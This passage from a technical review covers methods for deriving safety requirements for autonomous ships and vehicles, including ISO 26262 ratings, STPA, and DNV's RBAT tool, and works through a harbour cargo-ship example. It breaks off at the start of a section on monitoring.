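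Vague wording can be reasonable early in a project, when nobody knows the right number. The guide partly addresses the problem by requiring tests with operators. If an alarm has a time limit, for instance, developers must use a simulated event to check that operators can reliably finish the task in time. For the ship, this would mean testing the 30-second limit for taking control before relying on it.

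Task support requirements go further by including human performance. Each specifies how software will help a person with a task, the interface it will use, and the criteria the person's performance must meet. In the original proposal's example, a display of road hazards, drivers had to be aware of at least 60% of the critical information around them, such as vehicles in the blind spot and pedestrians on the road.

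To test this, 17 people drove in a virtual-reality simulator, which the researchers froze at intervals to ask what was happening. Drivers scored 51% on average without the display, 72% with hazards shown as arrows, and 74% with a radar-like display, so both designs met the 60% requirement. Some drivers may still have fallen below the threshold. The researchers based it on general findings about how much information people can take in, so a driver who reaches it is not necessarily safe. But the requirement is clear enough to criticise, and a designer can raise the threshold or apply it to each driver instead of the average.

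### Starting before the functions are fixed

Interface designers often join a project after engineers have chosen the sensors and divided the functions. By then they can improve how the system presents information, but they may not be able to add information it doesn't collect. For example, IF-2 requires three sources of speed data. If the shipyard has installed only one, no screen layout will show whether its reading is wrong.

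Fermilab's operators already work around such a limit. Their consoles can display at most five plots, which some operators attribute to the hardware. To examine a fault in detail, they have to close the windows that show the state of the whole system. Hill and colleagues recommend removing the limit if possible. Analysing the operators' tasks before the limit was set might have shown that they need both views at once to diagnose a fault.

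The remedy is to analyse the operator's work before the allocation is fixed. Coactive design encourages this because designers use its table to compare different performers for the same capacity. The method behind task support requirements includes this analysis in its early steps. Designers break down the goals, compare ways of dividing each function between person and machine, and specify the support the person needs for the shared functions. They choose the form of the display and build prototypes only after these steps. In the driving example, the designers compared automatic braking and avoidance with several kinds of warning before deciding to design a visual display.

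In a trial of the method's early steps with 19 people, the nine professionals found it easy to learn and helpful for considering human limitations. The ten students and novices found it harder, mostly divided functions at a high level, and paid limited attention to human factors. A project team without a specialist might therefore follow every step and still overlook what the operator needs.

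## Risk-based safety: from hazards to requirements

A team that overlooks what the operator needs may discover the omission only after an accident. Safety engineers try to catch such omissions earlier by working back from possible harms to requirements. Many ask what would happen if part of the system malfunctioned, and how dependable that part must be as a result. Others use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if every part works as specified.

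### From a malfunction to a safety goal

In a failure-based analysis, engineers rate each hazard, or potential source of harm, to decide how rigorously they must develop whatever prevents it. The result is an integrity level. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines four such levels. For a function that runs continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and the highest allows fewer than one in 100 million hours.

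ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of that standard, has levels A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers combine a malfunction with a driving scenario and rate the combination on three scales:

- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the scenario occurs.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or other people to prevent the harm.

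If the three numbers add up to 10, the level is D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives "QM" (quality management), which means normal quality control is enough. The engineers then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent the hazard, and the parts that achieve it must meet its level.

Companies normally keep these analyses confidential, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete one. The vehicle protects roadworks by following a work vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. A driver takes it to the site, and it then operates with nobody on board. The analysis produced 17 safety goals, and the table shows some of the ratings they are based on.

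| Malfunction | Driver on board? | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates unintentionally on the road | Yes | 3 | 4 | 0 | QM |
| Rolls slowly off the hard shoulder after stopping | No | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Steers more sharply than its specified limit | No | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Strays from the hard shoulder within that limit | No | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Display shows the wrong operating mode | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | QM |
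| Display shows the wrong operating mode | No | 2 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Does not react to a person in its path | No | 2 | 2 | 1 | QM |

Even unintended acceleration at road speed is rated QM when a driver is on board, because Stolte and colleagues assume that the driver would brake by instinct. A slow roll off the hard shoulder requires level B when nobody is on board, because avoiding a collision then depends on other road users, such as a truck driver whose view of the vehicle is blocked by the truck ahead. The two cases also differ in speed and place, but the controllability rating accounts for the whole change in level.

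The consequences of a display error also change when nobody is driving. A driver who sees the wrong mode is briefly confused and keeps driving. If the vehicle is empty, the crew ahead may think it is waiting, when the vehicle may in fact follow them into a slip road. Stolte and colleagues report that the project's experts had underestimated the work needed on the display and the control logic.

The analysis also includes a way to reduce the demands on complicated software. In early versions, the goal of staying on the hard shoulder had level D, which applied to the environment sensors and the control logic as well as the steering. The engineers then added a separate level D goal of limiting the steering angle. This allowed the original goal to drop to B, because a vehicle with limited steering drifts slowly enough for other drivers to react. On the cargo ship, a simple limit on thrust in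 the harbour could similarly reduce the demands on the navigation software.

Experts chose every severity and controllability rating by judgement, without measurements, and took several rounds to agree. The QM rating for failing to react to a person depends on people being able to step out of the way of a slow vehicle. Most people may be able to, but someone who has just broken down on a motorway might be injured or looking the other way.

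### Dangerous commands from working parts

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) notes that ISO 26262 defines functional safety in terms of hazards caused by malfunctions. Some accidents, however, involve no malfunction. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the engines on landing. The sensors on its landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers should have expected. The software requirements did not account for these signals, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

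STPA is a method for finding such cases in advance. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, which for the harbour are harm to people and damage to ships or the quay. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard more narrowly than ISO 26262 does, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings, such as "the ship is moving too fast to stop in the space ahead". "The speed sensor fails" would not qualify, because it is only one possible cause of that state, and naming it this early could make the analyst overlook others. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the ship must always be able to stop in the space ahead.

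Next, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom. The operator is at the top, followed by the navigation system, the propulsion and motion control system, and the ship itself. Commands go down and feedback comes up, and the operator can bypass the navigation system with the joystick. Each controller has a process model, its current information about the thing it controls. A person's process model is a mental model.

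The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Type | Navigation system slows the ship | Operator controls the speed by joystick |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | It does not slow the ship when the ship is above 5 knots in the slow zone | The operator does not take control when the navigation system has lost its speed data |
| Provided | It slows the ship when a ferry is close behind | The operator takes control when the video from the ship is several seconds old |
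| Too early, too late or out of order | It starts slowing the ship when too little room is left to stop | The operator takes control when too little room is left to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It stops slowing the ship when the ship is still above 5 knots | The operator lets go before the navigation system has resumed control |

Leveson and Thomas maintain that these four types are provably complete, although each can contain several cases. Every entry must specify a context, because a command that was always dangerous would not be in the design. Every entry must also lead to a listed hazard. The ferry example does not lead to the hazard above, because the ship could still stop in time. The list is therefore missing a hazard, namely that the ship comes too close to another vessel.

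Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen and why a correct command might not take effect. These explanations, called loss scenarios, lead to the detailed requirements.

**An unsafe action by the software.** Suppose the navigation system does not slow the ship when it is doing 7 knots. One explanation is that its process model contains a speed below the limit. A broken sensor could cause this, but so could two working ones. If both sensors measure speed through the water and a 3-knot tide is carrying the ship towards the quay, both will correctly read 4 knots while the ship approaches the quay at 7. The readings agree and nothing has failed, so someone looking only for sensor failures could miss the problem. An illustrative requirement would be:

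*NAV-1: In the slow zone, the navigation system shall control the ship's speed over the ground. If it has no valid reading of this speed for 2 seconds, it shall slow the ship and alert the operator.*

IF-1 already requires the display to show speed over the ground, but without NAV-1 the software could use a different measurement from the one on the operator's screen.

Letting go of the joystick before the navigation system has resumed control is an unsafe action by the operator. Inverting it gives the constraint that the operator must hold on until the system has taken over. The analyst still has to explain why a competent person would let go. The operator may also supervise a ship that returns to automatic control as soon as the joystick is released, and expect this ship to do the same. Here, the joystick springs back to its centre and the thrusters stop braking. The operator, thinking that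 the job is done, turns to another screen while the ship continues at 4 knots (about 2 metres per second) with nobody controlling its speed.

In another of Leveson and Thomas's examples, a mistaken mental model contributed to an airliner crash in Moscow in 2012. After a soft landing in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

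For the ship, the scenario leads to two requirements:

*OP-1: The operator shall hold the joystick until the display confirms that the navigation system controls the speed.*

*PROP-1: If the operator releases the joystick before then, the propulsion and motion control system shall slow the ship to a stop and sound an alarm ashore within 1 second.*

OP-1 depends on training and a clear display. PROP-1 is necessary because an operator who has misunderstood the situation will still think OP-1 has been met.

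### What each approach assumes about the operator

A failure-based analysis can treat a person as a cause of harm or as someone who reduces the expected harm. For example, according to Puisa, Bolbot and Ihle (2019), in *Development of functional safety requirements for DP-driven servicing of wind turbines*, the usual analysis for ships that hold their position automatically covers single failures, including accidental actions by people on board, and leaves other operational hazards for the ship's operators to manage. Puisa and colleagues object that people and software do not fail as a valve does, because they follow wrong instructions. That claim is too strong for people, who also fall asleep and press the wrong button, but an analysis should still look beyond "operator error".

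When the operator is a safeguard, the controllability rating can hide a large assumption about what the operator can do. Suppose a designer applied the car industry's scales to the cargo ship's failure to slow down, with severity S3 and exposure E4. If the operator could easily stop the ship, the rating would be C1 and the software would need level B. If the operator usually could not, the rating would be C3 and the software would need the stricter level D. A designer who wants to save money therefore has a reason to be optimistic about the operator, and can assign the rating without testing whether the operator could stop the ship.

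STPA makes it harder to leave the operator's actions unexplained, because the analyst has to write down what the operator thought was happening and what feedback led to that belief. That explanation usually suggests a change to the design. But Leveson and Thomas treat people the same way as other controllers. Their categories include a controller that ignores correct feedback or is busy with another task, though they offer little help in explaining why a person would do either.

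### Adding the operator's tasks and thinking

Puisa and colleagues found causes especially hard to identify for human controllers. They therefore divided the operator's work into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and listed ways each can go wrong. For example, operators may not notice until late that automation is gradually deteriorating, and a display that changes to an unfamiliar layout in an emergency may confuse them.

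Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, combined STPA with a classification of human error that accident investigators use. With five experts, they studied a remotely controlled ship that still has a small crew, and identified 10 control actions and 14 kinds of feedback. They trace one unsafe action, a late command to avoid a collision, through four levels:

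1. The operator makes the decision too late.
2. A cluttered interface and too much information have weakened the operator's situation awareness.
3. Simulator training was inadequate, and nobody monitored the operator's workload enough.
4. The company put throughput ahead of the design of the remote operations centre and the management of fatigue.

These levels lead to requirements for staffing and training as well as for the screen. However, the chain is a made-up example, not a real accident, and an analyst who uses all four levels will probably find a factor to list at each one, whether or not it contributed.

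The study also shows how much depends on the initial list of hazards. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of a crew on board as a hazard, and invert it into a constraint that the ship must not be left unmanned. This constraint would rule out the crewless cargo ship. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria, the lack of a crew is not a hazard for that ship, because a hazard cannot be a state that the system must normally be in to do its job.

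Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) starts from what each agent, human or machine, must do for an operation to succeed. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, 2019) developed it for collisions involving ships with operators ashore. The analyst first draws the sequence of events that could follow an initial event, such as another vessel appearing ahead. A concurrent task analysis then breaks down the tasks of the ship and the operator side by side and identifies those that depend on each other. According to UCLA's *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, the results include the tasks at the interface and how failures spread from one agent to another.

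In the harbour, this could reveal a problem with the 30-second limit. The ship's software starts counting when it sends the alarm, but the operator can only respond once the alarm arrives. If the link delays the alarm by 10 seconds, the operator has 20 seconds left. An analyst who studied the software and the operator separately might conclude in both cases that 30 seconds is enough. The designer could require the ship to start its fallback if the centre does not confirm receipt of the alarm within 3 seconds.

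The original method showed the path to success, so *A generic approach to analysing failures in human – System interaction in autonomy* (2020) added fault trees, which work backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of basic failures that could cause it. The trees are generic, so designers can apply them to ships with different levels of autonomy. The published evidence consists mainly of case studies, which show that analysts can use the method but not how much it misses.

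The Korean Register, which certifies ships, instead compares the autonomous ship with a conventional one in *Qualitative Risk Assessment Methodology for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025). Analysts describe each function by its inputs, its outputs and the agent that performs it, first for the conventional ship and then for the autonomous one. Like a concept of operations, this comparison can reveal crew work that the new design leaves out.

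### Which approach finds more

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more. The idea that STPA covers everything the older methods do is widespread, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) repeats it. But Leveson developed STPA and led a well-known comparison that favoured it, in which STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the aviation industry's standard process had omitted.

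Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) provide a more independent test in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups and had them derive software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group analysed one system with STPA, another with fault trees, and the third with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component could fail and what would follow.

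| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time needed | 116 min | 94 min | 88 min |

With STPA, the students wrote more requirements and covered more types, but took 23% longer than with FMEA and 32% longer than with fault trees. They still wrote slightly more requirements per minute with STPA. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so they measure how much each method produced, but not how many of its requirements the other methods missed or how good the requirements were. The types in the second row came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. With only one group for each combination of method and system, a few capable students could have noticeably changed the results.

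Some researchers think the older methods are still needed alongside STPA. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023) applies FMEA and STPA to the navigation software of an autonomous ship. The FMEA covers weaknesses inside each software module, such as an unstable algorithm, while STPA covers problems between modules, such as inconsistent data. In principle, an STPA analyst could trace an unsafe command back to the unstable algorithm, but someone examining that module directly seems more likely to notice it.

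Companies already combine the methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists fault trees, FMEA and STPA together, and describes STPA as useful for finding dangerous interactions that are not obvious. Five years later, during the San Francisco blackout, requests from Waymo's robotaxis overwhelmed the staff who answered them, so having a suitable method does not guarantee that a company will apply it to every interaction that matters. A report from the University of Queensland suggests combining parts of the methods rather than doing several full analyses. For a new system, analysts would take the control actions from an STPA diagram, then assess the causes and effects of each failure as in an FMEA.

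### Effort, consistency and ranking

Critics of STPA object to the work involved. A ship with 10 control actions requires at least 40 checks, and each unsafe action may have several scenarios. Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA has cost much less than older methods, and *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) cites a study of drivers and a four-wheel-drive system that found STPA much faster. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's beginners found the opposite. The work required probably depends on the analyst's experience and the level of detail. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about 10 hazards, grouping components, and adding detail later. Starting early can also save work, because requirements are cheaper to change than the ship itself.

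The results also depend on the analyst. Someone who has never worked with tides might not think of the scenario behind NAV-1. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The structure can reveal that nobody has considered incorrect feedback about speed, but someone still has to know that a working sensor can give incorrect feedback. Failure-based methods have the same problem. The experts who rated the protective vehicle warned that relying on expert knowledge alone could lead to missed scenarios.

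STPA's lack of ranking is harder to answer. STPA is a worst-case method by design, and Leveson and Thomas reject failure probabilities for software and people because neither fails at random. But a team with 200 requirements and a limited budget still has to decide which to meet first. Puisa and colleagues rank each requirement by the number of hazardous scenarios it protects against, which needs no accident statistics. However, the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios, and a requirement that prevents one likely and fatal accident could rank below one that prevents five minor accidents.

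*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) adds ratings to STPA for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, and *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* feeds the results of both methods into a network of probabilities. These additions bring back the need to estimate how likely a software flaw or a human mistake is. A more modest option is to rank requirements only by the severity of the outcome and the strength of the remaining safeguards. For the harbour, PROP-1 would then rank above a requirement for a clearer chart, because once the operator has let go of the joystick and looked away, nothing else is slowing the ship.

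## A full derivation for an autonomous ship

In the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a risk rating depends on three factors: severity, the strength of the remaining safeguards, and exposure, meaning how often the ship is in a situation where a failure could cause an accident. EMSA commissioned RBAT from DNV to help national authorities in the EU review early designs. There are no specific rules for autonomous ships, so without the tool each authority might accept a different level of safety.

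RBAT has 19 steps in five parts. Designers describe who or what performs each function (steps 1 to 4), work out what could go wrong (5 to 10), decide which safeguards count (11 to 15), rate the risk (16 to 18) and record the resulting requirements (19). In their April 2025 description of the method, Kvinnesland and colleagues apply the first ten steps to the control action "adjust speed". The harbour entries in this section are illustrative from step 11 onwards.

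### From "adjust speed" to a worst outcome

| Step | Entry for "adjust speed" |
|---|---|
| Performing agent (3) | Propulsion and motion control system |
| Guideword (5) | Not provided |
| Unsafe condition (5) | The ship fails to reduce speed |
| Causes (6) | Random hardware failure, systematic failure or systemic failure |
| Enabling condition (7) | A structure on shore, such as a quay, during harbour manoeuvring |
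| Exposure (7) | High |
| Operational restriction (8) | Speed kept below 5 knots |
| Worst outcome (9) | The ship hits the dock at transit speed |
| Severity (10) | Significant for people and the environment; minor for the ship and its schedule |

The analyst finds unsafe conditions by combining the control action with eight guidewords, such as "too much/too little" and "not followed". These guidewords overlap with STPA's four types of unsafe command. The analyst assumes that every other function works, so the failure here is that the propulsion and motion control system does not carry out a correct command from the navigation system.

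The causes fall into six categories: hardware failures, systematic failures, systemic failures, operator failures, environmental conditions and sabotage. Systematic failures come from mistakes in people's work, such as programming errors or poor maintenance planning. Systemic failures occur without any component failing, as when two working sensors do not detect the effect of the tide. Eight guidewords and six categories give 48 combinations for a single function. To keep the analysis manageable, Kvinnesland and colleagues group hardware, systematic and systemic failures in one scenario, and recommend a short note wherever two guidewords lead to the same result.

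An enabling condition is something that must be present for the failure to do harm. For example, a ship can run aground only in shallow water. Exposure is high if the condition is present for more than 10% of the operating time in that phase of the voyage, medium for 1 to 10%, and low for less than 1%. This scale is adapted from the car industry's and does not measure how often the equipment fails.

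The same failure can have several worst outcomes, and a restriction may help with only some of them. Kvinnesland and colleagues compare two collisions that could follow a loss of control in harbour:

| | Another ship | Sailing boat or rowing boat |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | High | Medium |
| Restriction | Below 5 knots | Below 5 knots |
| Worst effect on people | One serious injury, or several injuries | More than one death |
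| Severity | Significant | Catastrophic |

Without the speed limit, a collision might sink the other ship with many people on board. At 5 knots, the analysts no longer expect deaths, so the severity falls to Significant. Hitting a rowing boat can then be a larger risk than hitting a ship. The people in it have far less protection, and a cargo ship can kill them even at low speed, so the severity stays Catastrophic. There may also be fewer safeguards, because a kayak or similar craft may not appear on radar and so may not set off a collision alarm.

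Crediting the speed limit is questionable when "adjust speed" has failed, because that function keeps the ship below 5 knots. If the ship approaches at 8 knots and cannot slow down at the harbour limit, it has about two and a half times as much kinetic energy as at 5 knots, and the lower severity no longer applies. The method allows analysts to split a guideword into several scenarios, so here they should analyse a failure at 8 knots outside the harbour separately from a failure at 5 knots inside it.

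### Which safeguards count

The analyst first checks whether the failed system can detect and recover from the fault by itself. A ship's control system typically has a standby controller that takes over if the main one breaks. But both usually run software written to the same requirements, so an unexpected input can make both fail. A software fault can also disable the code that should detect it, for example by overwriting memory that the detection code also uses. The analyst therefore rates built-in recovery "Moderate" at most, the second-lowest of six effectiveness ratings.

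The analyst then nominates up to four mitigations outside the failed system. Each must be able to handle the original failure as if the earlier ones had had no effect. Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of a ship that starts to drive itself off position. If the operator tries and fails to take manual control of the thrusters, the next mitigation must cope with a ship that is still driving off. In the harbour, a second mitigation must be able to stop a ship doing 5 knots, even if the first would probably have slowed it to 3. The designer should also allow for the time lost on the first attempt, during which the ship gets closer to the quay.

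Mitigations must also be independent of the failure and of each other. A supervisor cannot be the agent it supervises, and a software supervisor normally counts towards only one mitigation. A person may make the decisions in several mitigations, but the analyst can credit only as many as there are independent ways to detect the problem, because a single missed alarm could otherwise defeat them all. An alarm from the failed system counts as part of that system's built-in recovery, so independent mitigations need another source of warning, such as irregular data from the system, a disagreement between systems, or the ship's movement.

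If a mitigation depends on the operator, the analyst asks whether the operator can perceive the problem, make sense of it, choose a response and carry it out. Misleading information, conflicting goals or too little time could prevent this. If the answer is uncertain, Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend analysing the operator's actions in more detail before deciding. The analyst then answers yes or no, and gives no credit to a mitigation that fails any criterion.

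For the ship that fails to slow down inside the harbour, the analyst might reach these verdicts:

| Candidate | What reveals the fault | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A standby controller in the propulsion and motion control system takes over | The system's own checks | Built-in recovery |
| The navigation system orders the ship to hold its position | The ship is not slowing as commanded | Disqualified, because it needs the system that has failed |
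| The operator takes the joystick, which has its own backup controller on the ship | An alarm from the navigation system | Qualified |
| The operator controls each thruster with a lever, through a second backup controller | The operator sees on camera and radar that the ship is too fast | Qualified under active supervision |
| The operator shuts down the thrusters over an emergency channel and prepares to anchor | Either of the above | Disqualified near the quay, because the ship would coast into it |

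In most of the earlier harbour scenarios, the ship's fallback was to hold position, but it cannot do that here because holding position requires working propulsion control. A designer who listed holding position as a general safeguard could easily overlook this dependency.

The operator also needs enough room to stop the ship with the joystick or levers. At 5 knots, the ship travels 77 metres in the 30 seconds that the operator has to take control, and then needs 165 metres to stop. If the operator spends another 15 seconds discovering that the joystick does not work, the ship travels 39 metres more. The levers can therefore stop the ship in time only if the failure happens at least 281 metres from the quay, plus whatever distance the ship covers before anyone notices the failure.

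Kvinnesland and colleagues illustrate a full mitigation analysis with a ship that has no valid voyage plan. The ship can still manoeuvre normally, so the difficulty is noticing that it is heading for danger, and spare joysticks and levers do not help with that. They propose three mitigations and credit two, automatic avoidance and an operator who sees the danger on camera or radar. They do not credit the operator's response to an alarm from the electronic chart, because some faults could disable both the alarm and the automatic avoidance.

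### Rating the risk

Built-in recovery alone gives an effectiveness of Moderate. Each credited mitigation raises it by one level, to Medium, High, Very high and finally Extremely high. Without built-in recovery, each of these ratings is one level lower. The harbour example has built-in recovery and two qualified mitigations, so its effectiveness is High.

The analyst uses severity and effectiveness to look up the risk level in one of three matrices, depending on the exposure. A High risk is unacceptable, and the designer must reduce it whatever the cost. A Medium risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards unless their cost is out of proportion to the benefit. A Low risk needs no action.

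| | Ship hits the quay | Ship hits a rowing boat |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Significant | Catastrophic |
| Exposure | High | Medium |
| Credited safeguards | Built-in recovery, joystick, levers | Built-in recovery only |
| Effectiveness | High | Moderate |
| Risk (illustrative) | Medium | High |

The two cases have different safeguards because a rowing boat can cross 50 metres ahead of the ship, which leaves too little room to use the joystick or levers. The High rating matches one in EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), where a possible accident with multiple deaths and only Moderate mitigation effectiveness was rated a High risk. According to Kvinnesland and colleagues, Medium is a typical rating because designers can often find only a few independent mitigations.

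The designer could reduce the High risk by keeping small boats out of the approach channel, lowering the speed limit, or adding a separate automatic brake that does not wait for the operator. For the Medium risk, the analyst should compare the ship with a crewed one that has the same failure, and the design may be acceptable if the risks are equivalent. A crew might control the thrusters from the machinery space or drop the anchor by hand, so the designer would have to show that the joystick and levers make up for having no crew to do this.

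### One operator with two ships

For each mitigation in RBAT, the analyst decides whether active human supervision, passive human supervision, software or nothing will detect the problem and trigger a response. RBAT has no formula for choosing between active and passive supervision, and the choice depends mainly on how much time there is and whether an alarm will sound. Active supervision may be the only way to catch a fault that causes no alarm, but choosing it commits the company to including continuous monitoring in job descriptions and procedures.

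In the harbour example, the analyst can credit the levers only because the operator is watching the ship. Under passive supervision, the navigation system's alarm would be the only credited way to detect the fault, so the analyst could credit only one of the operator's mitigations, and the effectiveness would fall from High to Medium. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect a drop of one level in many scenarios.

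Step 18 tests whether these assumptions still hold when the operator has other ships. RBAT analyses one ship at a time, so the analyst has to judge indirectly how an event on one ship affects the supervision of another. Kvinnesland and colleagues compare three arrangements for one operator with two ships:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Both ships arrive or depart at once, and both need active supervision | The operator will struggle to follow both, so mitigations that depend on active supervision may lose their credit |
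| The ships arrive and depart at different times | The operator can actively supervise one while the other needs only passive supervision |
| Both ships need only passive supervision throughout | The conflict disappears, but the analyst cannot credit any mitigation that needs active supervision |

Staggering the arrivals preserves the safeguards but somewhat reduces flexibility. It also adds the requirement that the remote operations centre shall not allow a second ship to begin its approach until the operator has finished with the first. The second ship needs a safe place to wait and enough battery power to wait there. Even with staggered arrivals, a fault on the ship at sea could require the operator's full attention while the other is docking.

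Passive supervision makes it easier to assign several ships to one operator, but the designer then has to replace the lost mitigations or accept a higher risk. Step 18 makes this trade-off visible. Experiments are needed to determine how many ships one person can watch.

### What the analysis produces

Kvinnesland and colleagues treat operational restrictions, qualified mitigations and assumptions as safety requirements. An assumption belongs on the list because a mitigation may lose its credit if the assumption turns out to be false. A separate list of actions contains possible improvements that the analyst has not yet credited. The harbour analysis might produce these entries:

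| Type | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | RB-1: The ship shall stay below 5 knots in the harbour, and below 2 knots within 300 metres of the quay |
| Mitigation | RB-2: If the ship does not slow down as commanded, the navigation system shall sound an alarm ashore within 5 seconds |
| Mitigation | RB-3: The backup controllers for the joystick and levers shall command the thrusters without using the propulsion and motion control system |
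| Assumption | RB-4: The navigation system and the propulsion and motion control system shall not share memory, processor time or input and output hardware |
| Action | Find out whether a flood of data on the ship's network could disable both backup controllers |

The analysis changes the original requirement to stay below 5 knots in two ways. RB-1 adds a lower speed limit near the quay, so that the operator has room to stop the ship if the propulsion control fails there. RB-3 concerns the ship's wiring and software, which the speed limit alone would give no reason to examine. If the shipyard routes the joystick through the main propulsion controller to save money, the joystick loses its credit. The levers lose theirs too if they take the same route, and the effectiveness drops to Moderate.

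### Ranking risks without failure probabilities

Analysts using RBAT do not estimate how likely the propulsion software is to fail. *RBAT Part 3 Final Report* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) explains that a systematic fault is typically present from the first day or introduced by a later modification, and stays hidden until particular circumstances reveal it. Engineers have no records from which to estimate the likelihood of a programming error that nobody has found yet, whereas they can estimate how often a type of pump wears out from records of many similar pumps.

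Other methods do estimate frequencies. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS*, written for the MEGURI2040 autonomous-ship project, gives each scenario a frequency index and a severity index and adds them. Both scales are logarithmic, so adding the indices is equivalent to multiplying frequency by severity. With its example scales, an accident that happens once a year in a fleet of 10 ships and causes several injuries scores 5 + 2 = 7. One that happens once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships and kills several people scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the two carry equal risk. RBAT cannot make this comparison. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the frequency estimates, which may be guesses for software failures.

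Leaving out probabilities has several drawbacks. A carefully developed control system gets the same rating as a carelessly developed one if both have built-in recovery and the same mitigations. Each mitigation normally adds one level, whether it would work 90% or 99% of the time. RBAT is meant to assess whether new uses of automation are as safe as conventional shipping, but analysts cannot add up the ratings to get a total risk for the ship. They therefore have to use judgement to compare the ship with a crewed one, one scenario at a time.

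Step 17 partly remedies this by letting designers argue for a better rating with other evidence. For example, an emergency stop that meets a demanding level of a machinery safety standard may count for two levels instead of one. For a function in frequent use, such as holding position, designers may calculate how likely it is to be out of order when needed. This brings back some probabilities, but only where data support them. Counting independent safeguards seems more honest than inventing a failure rate for an early design, but the ratings are probably too coarse for choosing between two finished ships.

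### What the trials found

DNV tested RBAT on three invented designs: a fleet of crewless cargo ships, a fleet of small crewless passenger ferries, and larger car and passenger ferries with a crew on the bridge. The cargo ships resemble the one in the harbour example. Each is 80 metres long, is supervised from shore, and carries up to 100 containers about 10 kilometres across the Oslofjord. DNV staff analysed the designs in three half-day workshops and covered the remaining functions afterwards.

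The worst outcome was usually multiple deaths, so severity barely distinguished the scenarios. Participants also found it hard to obtain more than two independent mitigations, especially when they analysed a broad function such as "perform navigation". A broad function involves more systems, and a mitigation that depends on any of them does not count. Another team could therefore get a better rating for the same ship just by dividing its functions more finely.

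EMSA reports two contrasting results:

| | Passenger ferry | Cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Perform navigation | Detect vessels and objects |
| Failure | Values are plausible but wrong, with no alarm | Hardware failure |
| Supervision | Passive | Active |
| Mitigations besides built-in recovery | None | Operator intervenes, ship holds position, ship drops anchor |
| Effectiveness | Moderate | Very high |
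| Risk | High | Medium |

The comparison suggests that active supervision is valuable, but it does not show how much of the difference is due to supervision, because the type of failure and the breadth of the function also changed. A fairer test would vary the supervision and keep the ship, function and failure the same.

The method changed considerably after these trials. The 2022 version rated risk only by severity and effectiveness, and did not consider operational restrictions systematically. The current version includes exposure and adjusts severity for restrictions such as the speed limit, which helps separate scenarios that would all have been Catastrophic before. *RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025) reports that users found the mitigation analysis the hardest part, both in tests and in real projects. DNV therefore added much of the guidance on detection, independence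 and supervision. Analysts also used to decide in advance whether a failure would cause an alarm. They now assume that it might not, so every independent mitigation has to work without an alarm from the failed system.

Hoem and Kvinnesland describe RBAT as the only method tailored specifically to the risks of autonomous and remotely operated ships, which is hard to reconcile with the Japanese procedure or the Korean Register's method. They also say that it can reveal risks that a conventional hazard workshop might miss. This is plausible given its focus on supervision, but they do not compare the two directly. Nor do they name the real projects or publish the projects' results. The evidence for RBAT therefore comes mostly from its developers, and an independent trial comparing it with STPA or a conventional workshop would be more convincing.

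At least three of the five workshop participants later co-wrote the method description, and none of the five worked as a remote operator. They discussed the failures without using a simulator. The cargo ship's rating of Very high therefore depends partly on their judgement that someone ashore would notice a vessel that the ship's detection system had missed.

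## Monitoring: what the operator is asked to notice

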